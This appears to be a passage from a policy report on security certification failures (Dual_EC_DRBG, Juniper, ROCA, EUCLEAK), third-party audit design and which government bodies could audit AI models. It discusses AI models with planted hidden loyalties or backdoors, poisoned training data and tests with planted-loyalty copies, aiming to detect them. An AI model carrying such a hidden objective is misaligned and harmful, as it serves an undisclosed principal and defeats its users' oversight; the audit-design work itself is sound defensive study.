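If whistleblowers lost the right to sue, the Justice Department could still bring cases under the Act. But most of the cybersecurity settlements began with an insider's lawsuit, so the department would have to find more cases itself. Losing whistleblower suits would matter most when a vendor's leaders had planted a hidden loyalty, because an employee might be the only person able to prove that the leaders knew about it.

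## What happened when certified security products hid flaws?

A buyer that doesn't want to rely on a vendor's word can ask for a certificate from an outside laboratory. Governments have bought firewalls, smartcards and encryption software this way for decades. Some of the certified products had serious flaws, and at least one of those flaws was deliberate.

### How a product gets its certificate

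Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The vendor writes a document called a security target, which defines the part of the product to be evaluated and the security functions it should perform. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) explains that a private laboratory then checks the product against that document, runs its own tests and looks for vulnerabilities. The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory. A national authority reviews the work and issues a certificate, which more than thirty countries recognise.

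Evaluation assurance levels (EALs), from 1 to 7, indicate how thorough the evaluation was. The United States no longer uses them and instead requires every product of a given type, such as a router, to meet the same published list of requirements.

FIPS 140 is a US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data, signs it and generates keys. Vendors pay a laboratory to test the module at one of four security levels. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security review the results. US agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive unclassified information must use validated modules.

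Certification under schemes like these takes months or years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023). The certificate covers only the version the laboratory tested. Both schemes have a shorter review for minor changes, but larger changes need new testing. When a vendor releases a security patch, customers may have to choose between the certified version with a known flaw and a fixed version without a certificate.

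The search for vulnerabilities is also narrower than many buyers probably assume. Drawing on experience as a laboratory evaluator, Patel (2026) explains in *SoK* that the US approach to Common Criteria requires evaluators to search public sources for known flaws that might affect the product, then test whether they do. Evaluators assume an attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. Patel recalls that researchers defeated a certified device for entering bank PINs with a small hole and a paperclip.

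### Dual_EC_DRBG and Juniper's firewalls

Encryption depends on random numbers that outsiders can't predict. In 2006 NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating them that the NSA had designed. It uses two public constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. They are related by P = dQ, where d is a number that should be infeasible to work out. Anyone who knows d and sees a little of the generator's output can predict the rest. Whoever chooses the constants can choose d first. CERT/CC's *Dual_EC_DRBG output using untrusted curve constants may be predictable* (2013) pointed out that the standard didn't describe where its constants came from.

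Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed publicly in 2007 that the constants could hide such a secret. NIST still approved the method, so laboratories could continue to validate products that used it. In September 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had planted a back door in the method. NIST advised against using it that month. By then 66 of the 401 validated implementations on NIST's list included the method, and six of those 66 offered no alternative, according to Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013).

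More careful laboratory work wouldn't have helped much, because the laboratories checked whether products followed the standard, and the flaw was in the standard itself. A cautious vendor could have remedied this by generating its own constants, but Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* quotes a clause that required the published constants in any application needing FIPS certification.

Juniper used its own Q when it added Dual_EC_DRBG to ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls, in 2008. The company said in 2013 that ScreenOS had countermeasures against the known weakness. ScreenOS was supposed to pass the output through X9.31, an older generator that FIPS 140 allowed, before using it. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) examined dozens of ScreenOS versions and found that, with the default settings, a programming error always skipped X9.31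 and released the raw output of Dual_EC_DRBG. The same error also skipped the FIPS checks for repeated output from X9.31.

Someone later got into Juniper's code and replaced its Q with a different one. In December 2015, Juniper announced that an internal review had found "unauthorized code" that could let an attacker decrypt private connections. Checkoway and colleagues found that the change replaced only a few constants. By then, ScreenOS had been vulnerable for seven years to anyone who knew the right d, though nobody has publicly shown that anyone knew the d for Juniper's original Q.

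For a model buyer, the replaced constant resembles the insider case, and the original standard is closer to the leadership case. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) says the leaks indicate a systematic NSA effort, so the suspected culprit was part of the same government that set the certification rules.

### Infineon's chips and Estonia's identity cards

RSA, a widely used form of encryption, relies on two large secret prime numbers. A software library on Infineon's security chips chose primes that followed too regular a pattern, so an attacker could sometimes work out a private key from the matching public key. Researchers led by a team at Masaryk University in Czechia disclosed the flaw, known as ROCA, in October 2017. Chips with the faulty library had been receiving security certificates since at least 2012.

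The pattern was detectable in the public keys, so a statistical test on enough of them could have exposed it years earlier. Either nobody ran the right test or nobody who did published the result. An auditor of a language model may likewise have plenty of outputs but not know which pattern to look for.

The flaw affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards, which people use to sign documents and vote online. EU members received a warning in an Austrian report on 20 June 2017, but the report named two other card products and their manufacturer, but not Infineon. Estonia's cards used a different certified chip with the same library. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the Estonian government did not learn of the problem until early September, close to municipal elections. It suspended the cards' certificates in November and let holders update them to a different form of cryptography.

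Better records of shared components would have made the warning more useful. Janovsky and colleagues built a tool that reads certification documents and traces references between products. It linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found 119 more that referred to those 16. Even so, finding Estonia's card took an expert who realised they should search for the library.

### EUCLEAK

In 2024 Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab disclosed another flaw in Infineon's chips, called EUCLEAK. When a chip signed a message, the time one calculation took varied slightly with a secret number. Someone holding the device could measure this variation from the chip's electromagnetic emissions and eventually copy its signing key. The chips were in YubiKey 5 security keys, which people use to log in to accounts, and in many other products.

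The flaw described in *EUCLEAK* went unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. Roche reports that one of the affected chip families supported certification up to EAL6+. The evaluations probably weren't independent, since laboratories can reuse earlier results and may share methods. If they had been independent, and each had a 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance of all 80 missing it would have been 0.95⁸⁰, or less than 2%.

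EUCLEAK was also hard to exploit. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) rated its severity at 4.9 out of 10 for the company's own security keys, because an attacker needed the key itself, special equipment and considerable expertise. The certification scheme could respond to a flaw once somebody else had found it. Heise online's *EUCLEAK* reported that some products certified by Germany's cybersecurity agency needed updated software and a new certificate after the disclosure.

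### The USB drives that shared an unlocking message

In January 2010 the German security company SySS reported a flaw in encrypted USB drives from Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim. The drives had FIPS 140-2 certificates, and the encryption was sound. But a program on the user's computer, not the drive, decided whether the password was correct. It then sent the drive an unlocking message that was the same for every password and every affected drive. Anyone who could reproduce that message could open a drive without its password.

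The weakness was part of the design, so the affected drives had it from the time they went on sale. Kingston recalled its drives, while SanDisk and Verbatim issued software updates. NIST initially thought the fault was in the software that authorised decryption, which was outside the module it had validated.

That may be a fair defence of the laboratory, but it does little to help a customer who bought the drive to protect files. A certificate that covered a model's weights but not its system prompt, router or search tool could leave a buyer with the same problem.

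### The curve seeds, which turned out to be innocent

NIST published standard elliptic curves in 2000, and they became some of the most widely used in cryptography. The NSA had supplied a 20-byte "seed" for each one. Hashing the seed produced a constant that defined the curve. The hashing prevented the NSA from choosing the constant directly, but the agency could have tried vast numbers of seeds until one gave a curve with a weakness only it knew about.

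Nobody could say where the seeds came from. The best story was that Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, had hashed a joke about deserving a raise and then forgotten the wording. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes an account of this, which adds that nobody could find archives to confirm it. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had traced the seeds to drand48, an ordinary random number generator, started from the time on the computer's clock. For P-256, one of the most popular curves, that time was 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

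Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the result with a separate program and calculated how many options the NSA had for planting a weakness. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, or roughly 2²⁶ possible starting times. Allowing a choice among the first 16 suitable curves for each starting time gives 2³⁰ options, or about a billion. The best-known proposal for hiding a weakness this way would have used about 2⁷⁰ options, a trillion times as many. Valsorda concludes that the finding rules out that method and leaves too few options for any back door of this kind.

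The generator produced about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda found no rule that accounts for the missing half. A bug in the original software may explain it. The allowance of 16 curves is large enough to cover these gaps.

A note made in 1997 with the program, the starting times and the reasons for each rejection would have settled the matter, because anyone could have rerun the program. Instead, people had to wait 26 years after publication for an answer. Suspicion of these constants was mistaken, but the NSA also left the constants in Dual_EC_DRBG unexplained, and suspicion of those was justified. A missing record is therefore weak evidence of tampering, but it leaves a buyer unable to tell an innocent vendor from a guilty one. For a model, the record should include the random numbers used in training, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a dishonest trainer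 can hide a backdoor in them.

### How common are failures?

Famous cases can't show how often certification fails, because few people write about the thousands of certified products that work. Janovsky and colleagues took a broader view by comparing Common Criteria certificates with the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of security flaws.

| Certificates | Number examined | With at least one known flaw | Share |
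|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 1,631 | 88 | 5.4% |
| Archived | 3,725 | 274 | 7.4% |
| All | 5,356 | 362 | 6.8% |

The true share is probably higher, because the researchers could match only 684 products, or 13%, to entries in the database. Just over half of these had a known flaw, but that figure is probably too high for certified products in general, since products often enter the database because someone has reported a flaw. Smartcard makers rarely report flaws there, and the study found only two distinct flaws in that category, one of which was ROCA.

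About 59% of the flaws became public only after certification, so the laboratory could not have found them by searching public sources. The other 41% were already public. Some of those products may have included a fix, but the certification documents don't show whether they did. One vendor waited until three years after certification to fix three flaws that had been public beforehand.

The figures give certification some support, because products that met stricter requirements tended to have less severe flaws. The correlation between assurance level and average severity was −0.28, on a scale from −1 to 1. Assurance level had a very weak correlation, or none, with the number of flaws. This doesn't prove that stricter evaluations made products safer, since vendors may seek high levels for simpler products or ones they already build more carefully. The study also didn't compare certified products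 with uncertified ones.

A flaw in one chip can affect many products. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) found that about a dozen chips underlie more than 10% of all products with Common Criteria certificates. The chip with the most dependent products, 77, contained the ROCA flaw. Germany and the Netherlands require the oldest part of a layered product to be re-evaluated every 18 months, but 23% of German smartcard evaluations relied on older certificates, compared with 1% of Dutch ones.

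The same study found that some vendors responded to a flaw by narrowing what the certificate covered instead of fixing the product. Vendors can also choose a scope that suits them from the start. The security target for one certified network camera assumed that its network was safe, so the evaluation probably didn't test attacks from the network.

None of these statistics separates accidental flaws from deliberate ones. A planted flaw should be harder to find than an average mistake, because whoever planted it could read the published tests first.

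### The case for certification

Laboratories do catch ordinary errors. Patel describes vendors that claim twelve encryption options when the product offers nine, and devices that accept a digital certificate the evaluator deliberately broke. If the vendor provides an honest list of components, evaluators who search for known flaws also reliably find old, vulnerable libraries. An agency buying a router would have trouble doing all this itself, and it would waste money for every agency to try.

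Certification also requires vendors to document how the product works, identify the exact version and write instructions for setting it up securely. Patel argues that seven of the nine common types of evaluation failure come from decisions the vendor could have made differently, often before it hired a laboratory. So certification can set a useful minimum standard, even though products with the ROCA and EUCLEAK flaws passed. Much of the disappointment comes from buyers who treat a certificate as proof that a product has no serious flaws.

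### What carries over to AI models

These laboratory tests work because the requirements form a list, so an evaluator can try each encryption option and compare the result with the correct one. Patel points out that a learned component has no such list, because its behaviour comes from training and people discover its characteristic failures instead of specifying them in advance. A requirement that a model "serve no undisclosed principal" is easy to write, but no laboratory could try every request, and experts may disagree about how a loyal model would answer a question about an enemy's strength.

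A laboratory could still certify much of what surrounds the model, such as whether the server refuses weights with the wrong hash and whether one employee can change training data without approval. These checks have clear pass or fail results. They would hinder a dishonest insider, as Juniper's experience suggests. They would do little against an outsider's poisoned documents, and they could expose dishonest leaders only if the certificate also linked the deployed weights to the process the laboratory examined.

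The government should write the security target itself, or at least set its minimum contents. If the vendor decides what gets evaluated, a certificate might cover the servers and leave out post-training, where Banerjee and Aarne think tampering is more likely to succeed.

A certificate that takes a year to obtain also fits badly with models that vendors replace every few months. Patel discusses certifying the process that produces a product and spot-checking individual versions, but notes that no scheme has a workable way to do this yet. Spot checks of a model could include replaying parts of its training.

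Each certificate should list the base model, the suppliers of training data and any models that wrote or graded that data. If someone found a hidden loyalty in one of these, agencies could search for the shared component instead of a brand name, which might save them the ten weeks that Estonia lost.

Dual_EC_DRBG is also a warning about requiring specific components for certification. If a government required every vendor to use the same official dataset, or the same model to grade answers for objectivity, anyone who corrupted that dataset or model could affect every certified model at once. Laboratories would then mark down any vendor that left out the corrupted component.

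## What separates useful assurance from paperwork?

A requirement gives a buyer useful assurance if it is harder for a dishonest vendor to meet than for an honest one, if someone independent can check it, and if failing it has a consequence. Certification laboratories are only partly independent, because the vendor chooses and pays them. The best evidence on how much that arrangement matters comes from pollution audits in India, where researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors.

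### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, usually from a private firm that the plant hires. The regulator could decertify an auditor for filing inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

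Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
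- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors made up many of their results. They reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, with most readings just below it. When the colleges measured the same plants, 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

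The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from using better firms.

A passing result therefore became much more informative. If all the auditors' errors favoured the plants, about 34% of the readings they reported as legal under the old system were really over the limit, compared with about 8% under the new system.

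Average pollution at the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be punished if their pollution was reported accurately. When its own inspectors found readings more than ten times the limit, the regulator warned the plant of closure or cut off its power over 70% of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, which suggests that accurate audits improve behaviour mainly where a bad result leads to serious punishment.

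Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. They also warn that the benefits could fade after two years, for example if the colleges began colluding with the auditors.

An agency buying AI could copy much of this system. It could choose the auditor, pay them from a fund that vendors contribute to, and have another team repeat part of the audit. But repeating an audit for hidden objectives would reveal less than repeating a pollution reading, so the agency would also have to test its auditors on models with planted loyalties.

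### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can happen when the company under scrutiny decides whether a rule applies to it. The law, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor and to tell applicants about the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others had broken the law.

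The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it, for example when the tool's score gets more weight than any other factor. Of two employers using the same software, therefore, only one might need an audit. An employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool wasn't covered, or might be hiding a bad result. *Null Compliance* is named after this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

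For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching for reports, partly because they knew of no central public collection. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, though more than 98% of those companies used software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Some employers or auditors had replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, erasing the record of earlier results.

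The published audits were also weak evidence of fairness. If a tool advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants, its impact ratio is the women's rate divided by the men's, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination. The city requires employers to publish these ratios but sets no minimum. Gerchick and colleagues found that most audits didn't report ratios below 0.8, but that many tools could fall below that level if the calculations included applicants whose sex or race was missing from the data.

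The city's rules left other important choices to the auditor. These include how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

Enforcement was weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the state comptroller, New York's chief auditor. City officials had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also called the city's hotline with questions about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department responsible.

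The law could put honest employers at a disadvantage. An employer that published a bad ratio might face a federal discrimination case, while one that kept quiet could say its tool wasn't covered. GSA's clause has a similar weakness, because the vendor judges whether a change to its model is material enough to report. A better rule would make every vendor file a return, even if only to explain why a requirement doesn't apply, so that anyone could see a missing return and know it was a breach.

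### The federal software form

The US government's experience with ordinary software shows how little a signature proves when nobody checks it. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) traces the government's software attestation form to the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which intruders hid malicious code in software updates that federal agencies installed. In 2021 President Biden ordered the government to buy software only from producers that attested to secure development practices. OMB made this a rule for agencies in 2022, and CISA released a standard form in March 2024.

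CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) required the company's chief executive or an authorised employee to sign the form. Some promises in it were fairly specific, such as requiring more than a password to enter the systems used to build software. Others were vague, such as making a "good-faith effort" to keep the company's sources of code trustworthy and recording where code came from "to the greatest extent feasible". The company could choose to submit an outside assessment instead of signing. A wilfully false statement could be a crime.

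A careless company could sign this form with less preparation than a careful one. In January 2025, President Biden signed an order stating that some suppliers had promised to follow good practices but left well-known flaws unfixed. Under the order (Federal Register, 2025), vendors would have to send CISA evidence supporting their forms, and CISA would check a sample of the forms against that evidence. The national cyber director would publish the results by company and product, and could refer failures to the attorney general.

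This plan would have added an independent check and made the consequences of failure more serious. President Trump removed the plan in June 2025 but left the form in place (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). On 23 January 2026, OMB dropped the government-wide requirement to collect the form.

In OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), the budget director called the process "unproven and burdensome" and said it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also argued that it neglected insecure hardware and kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs. Agencies may still use the form and may ask vendors for a list of software components.

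Some of the strongest criticism of this decision came from SAFECode, an industry group that promotes secure software development. Lipner wrote for the group in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the form wasn't especially burdensome, and that SAFECode's main concern had been that it covered too few practices. Lipner also warned that vendors would waste more time if each agency now wrote its own version. James Lewis, a former government official, told Cybersecurity Dive that dropping the requirement was "idiocy".

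OMB had a point that the process was unproven, since a signed form is poor evidence of secure software. Its complaint about the burden is less convincing. CISA estimated that each response would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, including gathering the information. That excludes the cost of following the practices, but a vendor with a good security programme would follow most of them anyway. The government abandoned the checks that might have made the form more useful without trying them.

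### What paperwork is good for

Even a document that nobody checks at first can be valuable later, because it makes the signer responsible for a specific statement. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, told Cybersecurity Dive that the form was a "backstop" that made it easier to bring a claim against a vendor that broke its promises.

A company can also learn how it works by writing things down. A vendor that has to name everyone who can change its training data may find that people who left years ago still have accounts. This helps protect against a dishonest employee, provided the company's managers are honest and act on what they find.

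Even false records help investigators. In Gujarat, the suspicious cluster of readings just below the legal limit was visible only because auditors had to submit numbers instead of just writing "compliant". For the same reason, a contract should ask for dates, hashes and counts instead of a statement that the vendor followed its policy.

### What it costs

Paperwork does the most harm when people think it proves more than it does. Some news outlets reported that New York's law made companies prove their hiring software was free of racial and gender bias, but it only required them to publish statistics. An official who sees a signed promise that a model has no hidden objective could make a similar mistake and give the model work that it shouldn't do unsupervised.

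Filling in forms also takes time from more useful work. Few people know how to search a model for hidden objectives, and a vendor would naturally ask them to write the reports. If ten agencies each wanted a different report that took a specialist two weeks, the vendor would lose 20 weeks of research that might have improved its methods, rather than the two weeks needed for one shared report.

Fixed audit costs burden small vendors most. A $200,000 audit is 1% of a $20 million contract but 20% of a $1 million one. A pool funded in proportion to each vendor's government sales would spread the cost more fairly. Agencies could also require less assurance for a model that drafts routine letters than for one that assesses military threats. But a small vendor's model can have hidden loyalties too, so company size alone isn't a good reason to waive an audit.

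### Rewriting three contract demands

Many vague demands become useful if the contract names the evidence, the person who checks it and what happens after a failure. Take a clause requiring a vendor to "maintain appropriate records of training data". A checkable version might be:

Before post-training begins, the vendor gives the agency hashes of the starting weights, data, code and settings. An auditor chosen by the agency later replays the run on matching hardware. If the vendor can't supply the records, or the replay produces different weights, the agency will not use or pay for the model.

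This check would catch a vendor that secretly added another dataset, and an honest vendor could pass it if its training was repeatable. The check would miss poison in the declared data, but investigators would have a record of it. The clause covers only post-training because replaying all of pretraining would cost too much.

A second common demand is that the vendor "notify the agency of material changes to the model". The agency could instead write:

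> Whenever the agency's software connects to the model, the server sends a hardware attestation report with hashes of the weights, system prompt, router and serving software. The agency's software sends requests only if every hash is on the approved list. The agency does not pay the vendor for time lost to an unapproved change.

The vendor no longer has to notice or confess anything, because an unapproved change stops the service unless someone defeats the hardware protections.

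The hardest demand to rewrite is that the vendor "take reasonable steps to ensure that the model has no hidden objectives". An agency can't check this directly, but it can check how well its auditor finds planted objectives:

> The agency chooses and pays an auditor, who has access to the weights and post-training data. The auditor examines the vendor's model alongside 20 altered copies without knowing which is which. A separate team has planted loyalties in ten of the copies and given the other ten harmless training. The agency will not use the vendor's model for high-risk work if the auditor flags it, misses any planted loyalty or wrongly flags more than one harmless copy.

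The separate team would need to prepare matching training records for the copies, so that the auditor couldn't identify the planted loyalties from the records alone. The vendor could keep all the weights inside a protected environment. If the auditor found all ten planted loyalties, the agency could be 95% confident that the auditor would catch at least 74% of similar ones, though loyalties planted by a careful attacker might be harder to find.

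## Which government bodies could audit a model, and who would check government itself?

An agency could hire a private firm to audit a model, but few firms have the clearances to test one on a classified network. Government testers can get those clearances more easily. In the United States, though, nearly all of them work for the president, which is a problem if the model is secretly loyal to the president or a senior official.

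### The candidates

| Body | Whom it answers to | Resources | Access to closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, at NIST | Commerce secretary | About $10 million a year | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| NSA's AI Security Center | Defence secretary and intelligence director | Secret | Not public |
| Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office | Head of research and engineering | Part of the defence budget | Through the department's contracts |
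| Energy Department's laboratories | Energy secretary | 17 laboratories, with some of the world's fastest computers | Agreements with individual companies |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Congress | More than 3,000 staff and roughly $800 million a year, for all its work | No general right to weights |
| UK AI Security Institute | British technology department | About £66 million a year in 2025 | Voluntary agreements with developers |

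None of these bodies appears to have said publicly that it tests American models for secret loyalties.

CAISI, which NIST has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has the mandate closest to auditing models for hidden loyalties. That mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, includes assessing "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' systems. For American developers, the centre leads unclassified tests of dangerous abilities, mainly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. The mandate neither requires nor forbids searching an American model for a loyalty to its developer.

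In 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, after earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. CIO Dive reported that the government can test these companies' models before and after release. It is unclear whether any of the agreements covers weights. The centre's known work on downloaded weights has involved Chinese models, and it has published only behavioural tests of them.

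The centre's budget would also limit it. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, published by Granted AI, puts that budget at $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in the previous two years. If the centre spent all of it on computing, it could replay about 0.25% of the training of the hypothetical 5-trillion-parameter model.

The NSA set up its AI Security Center in 2023 to protect AI used in national security systems and the defence industry. The center can draw on the agency's knowledge of foreign intelligence services, which would help it list likely principals. But after Dual_EC_DRBG, some buyers would hesitate to take the NSA's word that a product has no back door.

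The Pentagon's AI office both buys models and oversees their use. It awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. A month later, the department placed the office under Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering. Court papers contain a rare description of how the Pentagon tests a new Claude model. The department and its cloud providers give the model prompts that imitate real work, then compare its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic doesn't supervise the tests, and that independence is valuable, but the tests are only black-box, meaning they examine the model's outputs and not its internal workings.

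The Energy Department's laboratories may be the best equipped for white-box work, because they have the computers and staff cleared for nuclear secrets. The department's nuclear security agency has worked with Anthropic to test what Claude reveals about nuclear weapons. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to put a reasoning model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Neither project searched for hidden objectives, and hosting a model doesn't by itself give scientists permission to inspect its weights.

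Of the American bodies in the table, only GAO is outside the executive branch. It published a framework for auditing AI in 2021 and can demand records from agencies, but it is not known to have searched a model's internal activity.

The UK institute has published more relevant research than any of them, including the sandbagging game in which its auditors did badly. It would also have less reason to protect an American official. But Britain has its own interests, and the Pentagon is unlikely to give a foreign government a model customised for classified work.

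### Why the executive branch might not look

Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, argue that the executive branch has good reason to look for loyalties to a vendor or a foreign state, because a model with such a loyalty would work against it. It has no similar reason to look for a loyalty to its own leaders. It can also pressure the companies that could plant one, because it awards their contracts, licenses exports of the chips they need, approves their products for agency use and enforces antitrust law.

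Companies that depend on a regulator learn to anticipate what it wants, and might slant a model to get it approved sooner, even if no official asks them to. FAI's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* calls evaluation "dual-use" because the access that lets officials check a model also lets them influence it.

Both versions of the argument compare this with the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts it considered misinformation. A federal appeals court found that the pressure was probably unconstitutional. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, and did not decide whether the pressure was lawful.

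FAI wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the president's control. Congress could place it in GAO or another congressional agency, or revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995. The evaluator would have legal authority to test the models that government uses, and would report to Congress and, where possible, the public. Until it exists, FAI wants independent researchers to test the commercial versions of those models.

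The conflict of interest is real, but the executive branch is less uniform than the argument implies. A career scientist might report that a model is secretly loyal to a cabinet secretary. A new president's auditors would have good reason to look for loyalties to the previous president, which is another use for keeping weights in escrow. Neither check would help much while the administration that benefited from the loyalty was still in office, because the scientist's superiors could suppress the report.

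### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows how much pressure the executive branch can apply, and how quickly. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the dispute began.

Defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had passed an 18-month vetting process for a top-secret facility clearance. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude wasn't reliable enough for either, and offered to help the department move to another vendor.

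On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use emergency production powers to compel it. Anthropic refused. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, though some had six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute supported this ban on contractors.

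#### The case for each side

The Pentagon argued that it couldn't depend on a supplier that might withhold its product during an operation. Michael, who led the negotiations, said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. He also said Anthropic's leaders had suggested the department could call them in real time to request an exception to the restrictions. Thayer (2026) similarly defended the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that commanders face uncertainty when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses.

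Anthropic replied that its restrictions were only contract terms. It couldn't see the department's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model after the department deployed it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also told the department that the company did not object to the use its executive had questioned.

#### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth made the designation under two laws, which led to separate cases with opposite results.

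| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a hostile motive necessary? | The law targets covert sabotage, not open disagreement over contract terms | No |

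In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and she blocked the order to agencies as well (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

The Washington court disagreed about the motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court's view that the definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law covered deception, not a contractor's honest enforcement of its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

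On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Until the court rules otherwise, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

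#### Was there anything wrong with the model?

The government doesn't appear to have relied on any technical finding about Claude. Its whole rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, although the department's regulations called for a risk assessment from its intelligence chief. Michael warned in the memo that Claude could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". Lin found nothing in the record explaining how such a backdoor would work, or why the department's own tests wouldn't find it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its lawyers then argued that Anthropic might poison a future update.

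That last worry is reasonable, but it applies equally to every closed model the Pentagon buys, including those that replaced Claude. The Washington court accepted the concern without evidence of tampering, partly because the department can't use the same version forever. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

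If the ruling stands, a secretary may be able to exclude almost any vendor on these grounds without first paying for an audit. The vendor couldn't use an audit to clear itself, because no current method can rule out every hidden objective.

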